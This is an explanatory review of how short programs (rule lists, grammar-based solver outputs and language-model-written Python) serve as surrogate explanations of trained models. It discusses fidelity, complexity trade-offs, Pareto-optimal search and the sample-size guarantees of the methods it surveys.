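# Explaining machine learning models with short programs, and measuring how good the explanations are

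## What a program explanation is

A program explanation is a short executable program that gives the same or nearly the same outputs as a trained machine learning model, so that a person can read it in place of the model. The program may stand in for a whole model, for the model's behaviour on inputs close to one case, or for a single component inside a neural network. Program explanations are part of interpretable machine learning, the field that studies how people can understand what trained models compute. The methods for producing them come largely from program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that meet a given specification. *Programs as Black-Box Explanations* (Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin, 2016), a short position paper with a small prototype, proposed the idea using mostly older vocabulary.

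### Models, surrogates and fidelity

Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and smoking habits, and returns an output $f(x)$, such as "high risk" or a probability of 0.7. Training determines the function but does not produce a readable description of it. A neural network computes $f$ from many numerical weights, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, so looking at one weight or one tree reveals little about the output.

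A black-box model is one that people query for outputs without using its inner workings, often because a vendor sells only the predictions. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued for treating models as black boxes even when their inner workings are open to inspection. The same explanation method then fits every model, so an engineer can replace a random forest with a neural network without users having to learn a new kind of explanation. The explanation can also use words where the model uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that people can't read. Ribeiro and his colleagues conceded that black-box access may be unacceptable where law or ethics demands an exact explanation.

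A surrogate is a simpler model or program built to imitate another model. Its fidelity is how often, or how closely, its outputs agree with the original model's. A surrogate can reach high fidelity even when it is built only from queries to the original model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra a tool that returned only the predictions of a clinical model for stroke patients, and asked it for a formula that reproduces what the clinical model computes. Over 32 such models, the formulas reached a mean $R^2$ of 0.976 against the models' own outputs, where 1 is a perfect match. They had a median of 128 terms. A 42-term formula that the researchers fitted by ordinary least squares reached 0.959. GPT-6 Astra's formulas were therefore about three times as long for a gain of 0.017, and $R^2$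 does not measure whether people would want to read a formula of that length.

Fidelity is agreement with the model, not with the truth, so high fidelity supports claims only about the model. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, reported fidelity and accuracy separately in the mid-1990s. Their algorithm, TREPAN, grows a decision tree by querying a trained neural network for the labels of as many invented inputs as it needs. On congressional voting records, the tree agreed with the network on 95.9% of test cases and was correct on 90.8%. On a DNA recognition task, it was correct more often (87.6%) than it agreed with the network (85.7%). Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates that matched a neural network closely but predicted worse than a plain linear model trained directly on the data.

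Most surrogates are scored for fidelity on a finite sample of inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) distinguishes these from surrogates that match the model on every possible input. One algorithm achieves an exact match for random forests by compiling a forest into a single decision tree of minimal size with identical outputs. But even deciding whether a given tree matches a given forest on every input is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast in all cases as the models grow. The algorithm also requires access to the forest itself, so someone who can only send queries usually has to rely on a sample.

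Explanations can also be global, covering the model's whole range of inputs, or local, covering only inputs near a particular one. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) say that a global explanation lets the reader follow the reasoning behind every possible outcome, while a local one gives only the reasons for one decision. Local explanations are easier to keep short because a complicated function can be simple near a single input, much as a curve looks straight under magnification. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a short global surrogate may smooth away regions where the model behaves differently. A local explanation of a prediction for one patient is not guaranteed to hold for the next.

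### Trees, rule lists and rule sets

Three rule forms were already familiar as readable surrogates. A decision tree is a branching series of tests. The reader starts at the top, follows the branch that fits the input and finds the answer at the end:

```
Age < 30?  yes -> Diabetic?  yes -> high risk,  no -> low risk
           no  -> Smoker?    yes -> high risk,  no -> low risk
```

A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which only the first rule that applies counts, with a default answer for inputs that reach the end:

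```
if Age < 30: low risk
else if Smoker: high risk
```

A rule set has no order, and each rule stands alone:

```
if Age < 30: low risk
if Smoker: high risk
```

The list and the set contain the same conditions and answers, but they are different models. The list classifies a 25-year-old smoker as low risk. In the set, both rules apply to this person and give different answers. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, therefore add a tie-breaking rule, along with a default label for inputs that no rule covers. In their experiments on medical, school and bail records, the tie-breaking rule or the default label decided between 14% and 22% of cases. The advantage of a set is that a reader can interpret each rule by itself, whereas the third rule in a list applies only if the first two don't, even though it doesn't state that condition. When there are only two possible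 answers, a set can avoid conflicts. In the convention that Vidal and Ferry describe, an input is positive if at least one rule applies and negative otherwise.

### The case for programs

The 2016 proposal grew out of LIME, a method that the same three researchers had introduced earlier that year in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME explains one prediction by fitting a small weighted sum of features to the model's behaviour near that input. One of the researchers' examples shows a limit of weighted sums. A neural network classed the sentence "This is not bad." as positive, and LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", although, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, only the two words together make the sentence positive. A weighted sum of single words has no term for that combination, which a program can express with one `and`.

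Singh and colleagues argued more broadly that no single readable form suits every user and domain, and that a programming language can express all of them. To show this, they rewrote a decision tree, a linear model, a rule list and a rule set by hand in one small language. Some models get shorter this way. For example, a linear model might score a patient as 0.5 × Smoker + 0.4 × Diabetic − 0.6, with both features either 0 or 1, and predict illness when the score is positive. Neither feature is enough alone, so the model reduces to `Smoker and Diabetic`. A program can also mix forms, for example by placing a weighted sum at the end of one branch of a tree. A beginner can be given a rough sketch, and an experienced programmer a longer, more exact program. Singh and colleagues also hoped that existing software analysis tools could examine the explanation for complexity, security or privacy.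 They used the word "decompile" for explaining the local behaviour of a black box in this way.

These reasons are of uneven strength. The hand-written examples settle that the older forms fit into programs. That code is intuitive is an assumption, and a doctor or a loan applicant may not share it. The paper also appeals to the fact that programs can express anything a computer can compute, but its own language cannot. That language has true and false, `and`, `or` and `not`, the input features, numerical constants, addition, subtraction and multiplication, and if-then-else. It has no loops, no recursion and no variables. (The list even omits comparisons such as `>=`, which the examples use throughout.)

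### The objective

The proposal turns "a good explanation" into a minimisation problem:

$$\hat{p} = \underset{p \in \mathcal{P}}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, p, Z, \Pi_x) + \Omega(p)$$

Here $f$ is the black-box model, which returns 0 or 1, and $x$ is the input whose prediction needs explaining. $Z$ is a collection of copies of $x$ with some features randomly changed, and $\Pi_x$ gives more weight to copies that are more similar to $x$. $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of programs $p$ that the language permits. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the outputs of $p$ match those of $f$ on the weighted copies, and $\Omega(p)$ is the complexity of the program, for instance its number of lines. The explanation $\hat{p}$ is the program that minimizes the sum of the loss and the complexity. The formula doesn't use the true labels, so the loss measures only fidelity to $f$.

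LIME has the same objective but uses weighted sums instead of programs. Vidal and Ferry give a general version for any kind of surrogate, $L(g,h) + \lambda R(g)$, where $g$ is the surrogate, $h$ is the model and $R$ is the penalty on complexity. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much fidelity to give up for a unit of simplicity. The formula of Singh and colleagues has no $\lambda$, so the scale of $\Omega$ sets this trade-off instead. Penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 per line can therefore select different programs as the best explanation of the same prediction.

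### The prototype

Singh and colleagues built a prototype to find such programs. It first makes perturbed copies of the input and runs the model on each one, producing a small table of inputs and outputs. The paper does not specify the number of copies or the similarity function. LIME, the method the prototype follows here, weights samples by a function that falls off exponentially with the squared distance from $x$, and it used 5,000 samples in one timing run.

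The prototype then scores each candidate program with a weighted $F_1$ score, a standard measure for yes-or-no predictions:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the total weight of the copies on which the program and the model both output 1, $FP$ the weight of those on which only the program does, and $FN$ the weight of those on which only the model does. A perfect match scores 1. The search minimises a loss, which is the negative of the score. Copies on which both output 0 do not affect the score, so a trivial program can score high when the model gives nearly the same answer all around $x$. For example, if copies carrying 90% of the weight receive a 1, the program `True`, which ignores its input, scores about 0.95. A high score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of such a program.

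The prototype measures complexity by counting nodes in the expression tree, which is the program drawn as a tree of operations. In `(Smoker and Age >= 50) or Diabetic`, the `or` sits at the top, with `Diabetic` on one side and the `and` on the other. If every operator, feature and constant counts as a node, this program has seven. That is the limit, because the complexity penalty $\Omega$ is 0 for programs with fewer than eight nodes and infinite for all others. The hand-written rule list in the same paper opens with the condition `RespIllness and Smoker and Age>=50`, which uses all seven nodes on this count and leaves none for the rest of the list. The programs that illustrate the idea are therefore well beyond what the prototype could produce. The cap also removes the trade-off that the formula seems to include, because programs with two nodes and programs with seven both incur no penalty.

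Even under this cap, the range of features and constants allows far too many programs to try one by one. The prototype searches with simulated annealing, a method named after the slow cooling of metal. It keeps one program at a time and proposes a random change that grows the expression tree, shrinks it or replaces a node. If the changed program has a lower loss, the search moves to it. If the loss is higher, the search may still move, in the usual version with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the increase in loss and $T$ is a number called the temperature. For an increase of 0.05, the chance of accepting the worse program is about 61% at a temperature of 0.1 and under 1% at 0.01. The search therefore accepts many worse programs early on, which helps it move away from a mediocre one, and accepts few later as the temperature falls. The prototype lowers the temperature slowly,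 on a logarithmic schedule, but the program it ends with may still not be the best one.

### What the examples showed

Singh and colleagues tried the prototype on two public datasets, *adult* (census records used to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year) and *hospital readmission*. On each dataset, they trained a decision tree, a random forest and a logistic regression (a linear model for probabilities), then explained each model's prediction for one person. The decision tree served as a check, because a reader can follow the person's path through the tree and compare it with the program.

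On the census data, all three classifiers predicted correctly. The program for the tree was more compact than the path through the tree, which included a test of education that made no real difference for this person. On the hospital data, only the tree predicted correctly. Its program was almost correct, but it did not check whether the patient was alive. The programs for the random forest, the most complex of the three classifiers, were more complicated, though the cap on program size limited the difference to a few nodes.

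Singh and colleagues demonstrate the method on two inputs and claim little more for it. The paper has no table of fidelity scores and no comparison with LIME on the same predictions, so readers cannot tell how much the programs improve on weighted sums. No one outside the team tried to use the explanations. Singh and colleagues left user studies, loops, variables and faster search to future work.

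### What the objective leaves open

The formula has stayed in use longer than the prototype, partly because it leaves so many choices to its users. They must first choose a language, which determines what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which cannot be explained by listing which patches of the image are present. Later researchers chose very different languages. *Using Program Induction to Interpret Transition System Dynamics* (2017) describes a system that produces programs resembling LISP, an old and compact programming language. *Why did you do that?* (Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) uses logic programs to explain a neural network that had learned simple traffic rules. A US National Science Foundation grant record that begins in 2019 (NSF) lists regular expressions and temporal logic formulas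 among the forms that a University of Wisconsin–Madison project would synthesise. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) use a language model to write explanations in ordinary Python.

A richer language makes the search harder. Annealing can handle seven nodes, but each additional node multiplies the number of possible programs, and loops allow programs that never finish. Which loss to use, and which inputs to compute it on, are also open questions. Random changes to a patient's record can produce patients who could not exist, and a program's fidelity may rise or fall on them without changing on real patients.

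Complexity has no agreed unit. It can be measured by counting lines, counting nodes, or calculating description length, the number of bits needed to write the program down. A long chain of `and`s fits on one line but has many nodes, so line and node counts can rank the same two programs in opposite order. None of these measures takes the reader into account. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a 2014 position paper by Alex Freitas on comprehensible classification models, which contrasts a case where 41 rules were considered overwhelming with one where a user patiently worked through 29,050.

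## Choosing a language and searching it with a solver

The prototype by Singh and colleagues uses simulated annealing, which stops at some program without showing whether a better one exists. If the language is small enough, a solver can show this. A solver is software that, given enough time, either finds values that satisfy a set of logical conditions or proves that there are none. When the conditions describe a program that agrees with a model on certain inputs, the values specify that program. To use a solver, the user has to define in advance exactly which programs are allowed.

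### Grammars and syntax-guided synthesis

A grammar lists the allowed programs by means of replacement rules. This one permits small programs about patients:

```
B    ->  true | false | if Test then B else B
Test ->  Age <= 30 | Age <= 50 | Smoker | Diabetic
```

Each program starts as `B`, and replacements continue until no `B` or `Test` is left. Four replacements give `if Smoker then true else false`, and replacing a `B` with another `if` makes the program longer. Suppose a model treats patients differently once they are over 40. No program in this grammar can reproduce that, because every program gives the same output for a 35-year-old and a 45-year-old who are otherwise alike. Adding the test `Age <= 40` would fix the problem but would also give the search more programs to go through.

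Syntax-guided synthesis, or SyGuS, is the automatic search for a program that fits given examples and obeys a given grammar. With a black-box model it usually runs like this:

1. The user runs the model on a set of inputs and records the outputs.
2. The solver proposes a candidate program from the grammar.
3. It checks whether the candidate gives the recorded output on every example.
4. If the candidate fails on some example, that example is a counterexample. The solver uses it to rule out other programs that would fail in the same way, and proposes a new candidate.
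5. The search ends when a candidate has no counterexample.

*Formal XAI via Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Bjørner, Judson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with three tiny images of handwritten digits, one that the model labels 7 and two that it labels 1. From the 7 and one of the 1s, a solver might produce `if p[4,2] > p[4,3] then 7 else 1`, where `p[4,2]` is the darkness of one pixel. This program outputs 7 for the third image, which the model labels 1, so the next program has to fit all three. The paper prints a program with the condition `p[4,2] > p[4,3] or p[4,2] > p[4,4]`. This must be a slip, because the first comparison already holds for the third image, so adding an alternative with `or` cannot change the output there, whereas `and` could. The paper also gives a simpler program, `if p[2,2] > p[2,3] then 7 else 1`, which is no longer than the program for two images, so more examples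 do not always require a longer program.

Step 3 checks the program only against the recorded examples, so the finished program provably agrees with the model on those examples but may disagree on other inputs. A related method, pacX, adds a probabilistic guarantee for other inputs.

### Mimic programs

Bjørner and colleagues use the term "mimic program" for a program that agrees with a model on every recorded example. They searched for such programs with cvc5, a solver that handles arithmetic as well as logic, and wrote one grammar for images and another for tables.

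The image grammar contains true, false, if-then-else and a comparison of one pixel with another. It has no `and`, but `if A then B else false` is equivalent to `A and B`. Bjørner and colleagues left out comparisons with fixed numbers because they would enlarge the search and because people find `x > y` easier to understand than `x + 0.29 > y - 0.12`. As a result, brightening the whole picture doesn't change a program's output, since the order of any two pixels stays the same. Bjørner and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it can be a fault in an explanation, because if brightening a picture changes the network's output, no program in this grammar can show it.

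The tabular grammar, by contrast, compares features only with constants, because comparing a patient's blood pressure with the patient's age would mean little. Each feature has its own constants, taken from the data. Quartiles are the three values that cut a feature's data into four equal parts, sextiles the five that cut it into six, and octiles the seven that cut it into eight.

The choice of grammar strongly affects how many programs there are to search. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 28 by 28 pixels, so a single comparison of two different pixels can take 613,872 forms. The tabular data were the Pima Indians diabetes records, which have eight features. Comparing each feature with its quartiles, in either direction, gives 48 possible conditions, and using octiles gives 112. For 100 images, cvc5 took 19 seconds on average, and the time rose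 steeply with each added batch. For the diabetes records, it almost always took less than a second. The two tasks differ in more than their grammars, but Bjørner and colleagues also warn that even a slightly richer image grammar can slow the search enormously.

For the image experiment, Bjørner and colleagues explained a network that tells 1s from 7s with 99% accuracy. The programs for 100 images compared 13 pixels on average over ten runs. Decision trees from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, needed 51 pixels for the same images, although the library built them orders of magnitude faster. The difference in pixel count could come from the search method, the language, or both, and the experiment does not separate them. In the trees' language, each test compares one pixel with a constant. The one program for 100 images that Bjørner and colleagues print in full is larger than the average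 suggests, with 19 comparisons of 23 different pixels.

Bjørner and colleagues then tested the programs on images that the solver had not used. Programs built from only 40 images agreed with the network about 90% of the time, and the decision trees did worse. A program that always outputs 1 would agree about half the time, so 90% is a real gain. But they sampled only 10 images in each of ten runs. With 100 comparisons in all, chance alone could move a figure of 90% by about six percentage points in either direction.

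The size advantage disappeared on the diabetes records. The programs were as large as the scikit-learn trees and deeper, so a reader has to follow more tests to trace a single prediction. Program size also grew linearly with the number of examples, even though the network stayed the same, so it partly reflects the sample rather than the model. A mimic program must get every example right, so it needs extra branches for cases that break the general pattern, and a larger sample contains more of them.

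Bjørner and colleagues also tried a fourth set of constants, taken from the splits of a decision tree. Programs with these constants agreed with the network slightly more often than programs with quartiles or octiles. But they trained the tree on the test data, which also supplied the points for measuring agreement, so the small gain may not carry over to new patients.

The same experiment compared local and global explanations. The local programs came from the 20 or 40 training patients most similar to one patient, and the global programs from the same number of patients drawn at random. Near the chosen patient, the local programs agreed with the network slightly more often. Bjørner and colleagues report that the global programs agreed more often once the comparison included at least the 240 nearest test patients. The figure of 240 does not match their description of the data, because an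 80/20 split of 768 records leaves about 154 test patients.

### Choosing the examples

Random examples are wasteful when the model's output depends on only a few of many possible conditions. *Logic Extraction for Explainable AI* (Jha) describes an algorithm that chooses its own inputs. The grammar has `and`, `or`, `not` and a long list of yes-or-no conditions that the user understands. The algorithm starts with two inputs on which the model gives different outputs. A solver then constructs a third input that matches the first on half of the conditions where the two differ and matches the second on the rest. The model's output on the third input must equal its output on one of the first two, so the algorithm replaces that one with the third input and repeats the step. If the first two inputs differ in 1,000 conditions, about ten queries are enough to find one condition that changes the output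 by itself.

The algorithm then looks for further relevant conditions, once with the condition it has found set to true and once with it set to false. It stops when

$$m = 2^k \ln\frac{1}{1-\kappa}$$

random inputs all produce the same output. Here $k$ is the largest number of conditions that the explanation may depend on, and $\kappa$ is the required confidence. For three conditions and 95% confidence, $m$ is 24. The length of the list affects only the halving steps, so the number of queries grows logarithmically with it. A user can therefore include every condition that might matter. But the number of queries grows exponentially with $k$, so the method is practical only if the explanation really does depend on few conditions.

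RICE, which Paçacı and colleagues used to produce the logic programs for their traffic-rule network, also selects its examples. It varies one input at a time and records the points where the output flips. For a red traffic light, the network switched from "stop" to "go" when the distance to the light reached 60 metres. The synthesiser could not handle all three light colours together, so Paçacı and colleagues gave it only four examples, all with a red light. It returned a correct program that outputs 0 (stop) below a distance of 0.6 and 1 (go) otherwise. Their English version of this program swaps the two outputs, so a reader would conclude that the car drives on when it is close to a red light. The synthesiser also failed to find programs for networks with an accuracy under 90%.

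### Finding every Pareto-optimal explanation

A mimic program has to match every example, so a handful of exceptions can make it long. *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (Torfah, Shah and colleagues, 2021) allows mismatches and gives each explanation two scores, correctness and explainability. Correctness is the explanation's fidelity to the model on a sample of the model's inputs and outputs. The user defines explainability, which in the paper's experiments is higher for explanations with fewer nodes and with tests that the user prefers. An explanation is Pareto-optimal if no other permitted explanation improves one score without lowering the other. The method finds one explanation for every Pareto-optimal pair of scores, and the user chooses among them.

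The explanations are decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin, so two paths can share the remaining tests. The user supplies the possible tests and the maximum number of nodes.

Torfah and colleagues translate the search into weighted MaxSAT, in which a solver looks for values that satisfy every hard condition and maximize the total weight of the soft conditions that hold. The values specify which test stands at each node and where each branch leads. The hard conditions ensure that these choices form a proper diagram and define its output for each sample. Each sample also has a soft condition, which holds if the diagram's output matches the model's. Other soft conditions reward unused nodes and preferred tests. A single run of the solver therefore returns the diagram with the highest weighted sum of correctness and explainability.

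To find the other Pareto-optimal diagrams, the algorithm divides up the space of possible scores. Suppose the solver has found a diagram with correctness $c$ and explainability $e$. This diagram is Pareto-optimal, because the solver would have returned any permitted diagram that was at least as good on both scores and better on one. Any Pareto-optimal diagram with different scores must therefore have correctness above $c$ and explainability below $e$, or the reverse. The algorithm searches these two regions separately by adding a hard condition that limits the explainability score. It divides a region again whenever it finds a new diagram there, and stops when no regions are left. The search always ends because the explainability score has a fixed number of decimal places and so can take only finitely many values.

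Their main example is an airplane that steers along a runway by camera. A monitoring module decides whether to trust the camera system, based on the time of day, the clouds and the plane's starting position. In the slides of their talk, Torfah and colleagues give the time of day a preference weight of 4, the starting position 2 and the clouds 1. One of the Pareto-optimal diagrams amounts to this program:

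```
if start is within 0.5 m of the centreline: trust
else if start is within 2.5 m and it is morning: trust
else: alert
```

This diagram has a correctness of 0.90 and an explainability of 0.89. Torfah and colleagues show two other diagrams next to it. The last column of the table gives the values of $w$ for which each of the three scores highest on a weighted sum, with weight $w$ on correctness and $1-w$ on explainability.

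| Diagram | Correctness | Explainability | Highest weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most explainable | 0.61 | 0.95 | $w$ below about 0.17 |
| The program above | 0.90 | 0.89 | $w$ from about 0.17 to 0.82 |
| Most accurate | 0.94 | 0.71 | $w$ above about 0.82 |

The limits follow from the differences between the scores. Compared with the program above, the most explainable diagram scores 0.06 higher on explainability and 0.29 lower on correctness, so its weighted score is higher only if $0.06(1-w) > 0.29w$, or $w < 0.06/0.35 \approx 0.17$. The most accurate diagram scores 0.04 higher on correctness and 0.18 lower on explainability, so its weighted score is higher only if $w > 0.18/0.22 \approx 0.82$. A user who tried weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 would get the program above each time and would not find out that 94% agreement was possible.

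Trying more weights can still miss a Pareto-optimal diagram. Suppose a fourth diagram had scores of 0.92 and 0.79. It would be Pareto-optimal among the four, because none of the other three is at least as good on both scores. But it lies just below the straight line between the program above and the most accurate diagram, so one of those two always has a higher weighted sum. Searching region by region would still find it, because the limits on explainability can exclude both of those two.

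A Pareto-optimal explanation can still be a poor one. A correctness of 0.61 is low, since always giving the more common output would score at least 0.5. The explainability scores also depend on preference weights the user chose, and no one tested whether people understand a diagram scoring 0.89 better than one scoring 0.71.

Torfah and colleagues ran the method on the monitoring module and on two neural networks, one that decides on bank loans and one that predicts whether a theorem prover (software that searches for mathematical proofs) will solve a problem. With 333 samples, the solver found seven Pareto-optimal diagrams for the monitoring module. Half of the solver runs took less than 6 seconds, but the slowest took more than 6 minutes. With 555 samples, the solver found only five such diagrams, so which explanations count as best depends partly on the sample.

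The loan example shows how a language can exclude the right answer. Torfah and colleagues trained the network on invented data in which most applicants aged 18 to 29 were refused a loan, as were applicants aged 30 to 49 with a monthly income under 6,000 dollars. But the tests in the diagrams divide ages at 35 and 60. Every diagram therefore gives the same answer for a 25-year-old and a 32-year-old who both earn 7,000 dollars, if their other details match. The rule behind the data treats these two applicants differently, so no permitted diagram can state it.

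Torfah and colleagues also tried 15 different weights in MinDS, a tool that learns rule sets by optimising a weighted sum of accuracy and simplicity. Some of the rule sets were equivalent to Pareto-optimal diagrams, but other diagrams had no equivalent rule set. MinDS was much faster on the loan network, where its slowest run with 365 samples took 26 seconds, compared with 388 seconds for the new method. They ran MinDS mainly to see whether its running times varied as much as those of their own method. They consider a direct comparison unfair, because the tools define explainability differently and MinDS does not try to find every Pareto-optimal explanation.

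### How many samples are enough

The correctness score comes from a sample, and a diagram can fit a small sample by luck. Torfah and colleagues set the sample size with a formula from learning theory:

$$m = \left\lceil \frac{\log(|\mathcal{E}|/\delta)}{\epsilon} \right\rceil$$

Here $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of permitted diagrams, $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The airplane benchmark uses a $\delta$ of 0.05, which makes the logarithm about 16.65. Dividing this by an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 gives 333 samples, and dividing it by an $\epsilon$ of 0.03 gives 555.

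The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 95%, the diagram with the highest correctness on the sample is at most $\epsilon$ less faithful, over all inputs, than the best permitted diagram. If the best permitted diagram agrees with the model on 80% of inputs and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the chosen diagram is only guaranteed to agree on at least 75%. A language that can't express a faithful explanation therefore gives a poor one even when the guarantee holds.

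The formula also assumes that some permitted diagram matches the model exactly. For the airplane benchmark this is hard to believe. The monitoring module is itself a decision tree with more than 800 nodes, and the diagrams have at most seven. Without the assumption, the required sample size is

$$m = \left\lceil \frac{2\log(2|\mathcal{E}|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2} \right\rceil$$

which comes to roughly 14,000 samples for an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 and 38,000 for 0.03. The MaxSAT problem grows in proportion to the number of samples, and one solver run for the loan network already took almost 22 minutes with 608. The sample sizes that the method can handle are thus far below the ones that the weaker assumption requires.

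### Tree search with a solver check

In 2025 the same five researchers, together with Aniruddha Joshi, published a faster method that promises less. Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, use a quick search to find good explanations and a solver only to check and improve them. The explanations are decision trees with at most five tests. A grammar builds each tree from a single unfinished node `N`, which a test or a final label can replace:

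```
N  ->  time[N, N, N]  ->  time[alert, N, N]  ->  ...
```

The search method is Monte Carlo tree search, which is best known from game-playing programs and here treats each replacement as a move. From a partly finished tree, it makes random moves until the tree is complete, then computes the result's correctness and explainability. These scores guide later moves towards more promising partial trees. The search keeps a collection of the best trees so far, none of which is beaten by another on both scores, so a user can stop at any time and still have trees to examine.

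When the time for this search runs out, a SAT solver, which decides whether true-or-false values can satisfy a formula, examines the trees one by one. For each tree, it searches a small window above the current scores for another tree that is at least as good on both scores and better on one. If there is such a tree, it replaces the old one and the solver examines it in turn. If there is none, the current tree is locally Pareto-optimal.

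This guarantee is limited because it only rules out better trees within a fixed window of correctness and explainability. In most of the experiments, the correctness window covered ten additional matching samples, out of about 435 to 590. A locally Pareto-optimal tree may therefore have an equally simple alternative that matches the model on fifty more samples, though not one that matches it on one to ten more. The explainability window was 5 points. In three of the four main benchmarks, every test in a tree had the same preference weight, and a tree with $n$ tests scored $20 - n$. Trees with one to five tests score between 15 and 19, so the window covered the whole range, and only the limit on correctness made the check local.

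Joshi and colleagues compared their tool, ALPO, with the 2021 tool, Synplicate, which they restricted to decision trees. Each tool had 20 minutes per benchmark, and ALPO spent half of it on the tree search. Synplicate finished on two of the four main benchmarks: the airplane module and Balance Scale, a small dataset about which side of a scale tips down. Together these have twelve Pareto-optimal points, and ALPO's tree search found eight of them before the solver check began. For the airplane module, only one tree from the search was not Pareto-optimal. The solver replaced it with one that was, raising correctness from 0.916 to 0.918, a difference of one sample.

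The other two benchmarks were Car Evaluation, with six features, and Yeast, with eight. Synplicate returned no explanation for either in 20 minutes. ALPO returned at least four trees for each and confirmed two of them as locally Pareto-optimal. With five minutes, ALPO confirmed fewer trees but still some on each benchmark, while Synplicate found one point for Balance Scale and none for the other two. No one knows how close ALPO's trees for Car Evaluation and Yeast come to the true optimum, because Synplicate, the only tool that could have supplied the comparison, did not finish.

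The problems are also small. The networks for Balance Scale, Car Evaluation and Yeast had four hidden layers of seven neurons each, and the grammar divided every numerical feature into three ranges. Joshi and colleagues dropped the assumption that some permitted tree matches the model exactly, but they kept the samples small by accepting a much larger error. Their sample sizes guarantee only that a correctness score is within 0.25 of the tree's true agreement with the model, with 90% confidence. A tree that scores 0.92 might therefore agree with the model on as few as 67% of inputs.

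## Having a language model write the program

A solver needs a small grammar fixed in advance, but a large language model can write programs in a full programming language because it was trained on large amounts of human-written code. Its programs come with no proof that they are correct, so researchers treat each one as a guess and test it by running it.

### The procedure

Published methods differ in detail, but the fullest version has seven steps:

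1. Record what the model does on a set of inputs.
2. Summarise the record in a prompt.
3. Ask a language model for programs that would produce the same behaviour.
4. Run the programs and discard those that crash.
5. Score the rest by how closely their output matches the record.
6. Show the language model the inputs on which its program did worst, and ask for a revision.
7. Choose among the programs by their scores on held-out inputs, which the language model has not seen.

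The last step guards against programs that merely store the recorded answers. Such a program can score perfectly in step 5 and fail on every new input.

The summary in step 2 limits what the language model can find. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used small language models to write programs that predict an agent's next action. (This is a different Jha from the one who designed the halving algorithm.) For a simulated household robot, the programs predicted 54% of actions correctly when the language model worked directly from the records, but only 16% when it first had to describe the records in words. In one case from a simpler grid world, the language model described an agent as exploring at random when it was following a fixed patrol route.

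In preliminary tests, Jha and colleagues found that when a program crashed, asking the language model to start over worked better than showing it the error message and asking for a repair.

### What this gains and loses against a solver

The programs can be ordinary Python and can call existing libraries. Hayes and colleagues allow spaCy and NLTK, which identify parts of speech and the grammatical dependencies between words. A program can then link each adjective to its noun in a few lines, whereas a solver's grammar would have to include a whole parser. The models being explained can also be much larger than the small networks in the solver experiments. Hayes and colleagues explain components of a language model with about three billion parameters.

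A language model doesn't provide a solver's guarantee. It may miss a program that another attempt might find, and even when it finds one that fits, a shorter or more faithful program may exist.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared a language model with exhaustive search on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a hidden rule, and the task is to apply the rule to a new grid. For every wrong answer that people gave, they looked for a small change to a correct program that would make it produce the same wrong answer. An exhaustive search of more than 16 million single-line changes took about 16 hours on 52 processor cores and reproduced 25.8% of the wrong answers. A language model with 15 attempts per answer reproduced about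 52%. The model could change up to eight lines at once, which allows too many combinations to search exhaustively. But it found only 89% of the matching programs that the exhaustive search had found.

### Programs for attention heads

Hayes and colleagues applied the full procedure to attention heads. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attention head is a component that decides how much each token draws on each other token. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, it computes an $n \times n$ matrix of weights:

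$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The head computes $Q$ and $K$ from the previous layer's output, and each contains one list of $d_k$ numbers per token. Their product measures how well each pair of tokens matches, and the softmax function turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. Row 3 of $A$, for instance, contains the third token's attention weights.

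The program receives only the text of the sentence and has to return the matrix. One of the simplest possible programs makes every token attend to the first one:

```
def predict_attention_map(sentence):
    tokens = gpt2_tokenize(sentence)
    weights = np.zeros((len(tokens), len(tokens)))
    weights[:, 0] = 1
    return tokens, weights
```

Such a program describes where a head draws information from, but not what information the head passes on. That depends on another set of numbers, which the program does not cover.

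The four models were BERT-base and GPT-2-small, with 144 attention heads each, TinyLlama-1.1B, with 704, and Llama-3B, with 672. BERT's heads can attend to tokens on both sides, while the other models' heads can attend only to the current token and earlier ones. Hayes and colleagues recorded the heads' attention on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. They put the strongest 2.5% of the attention weights into a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. Their printed example is for a GPT-2 head in which almost every token attends to itself. The prompt also lists patterns to look for, such as attention to the previous token, to the first token or to the main word of a phrase. Like a grammar, these hints steer the language model toward certain kinds of program, but it can ignore them.

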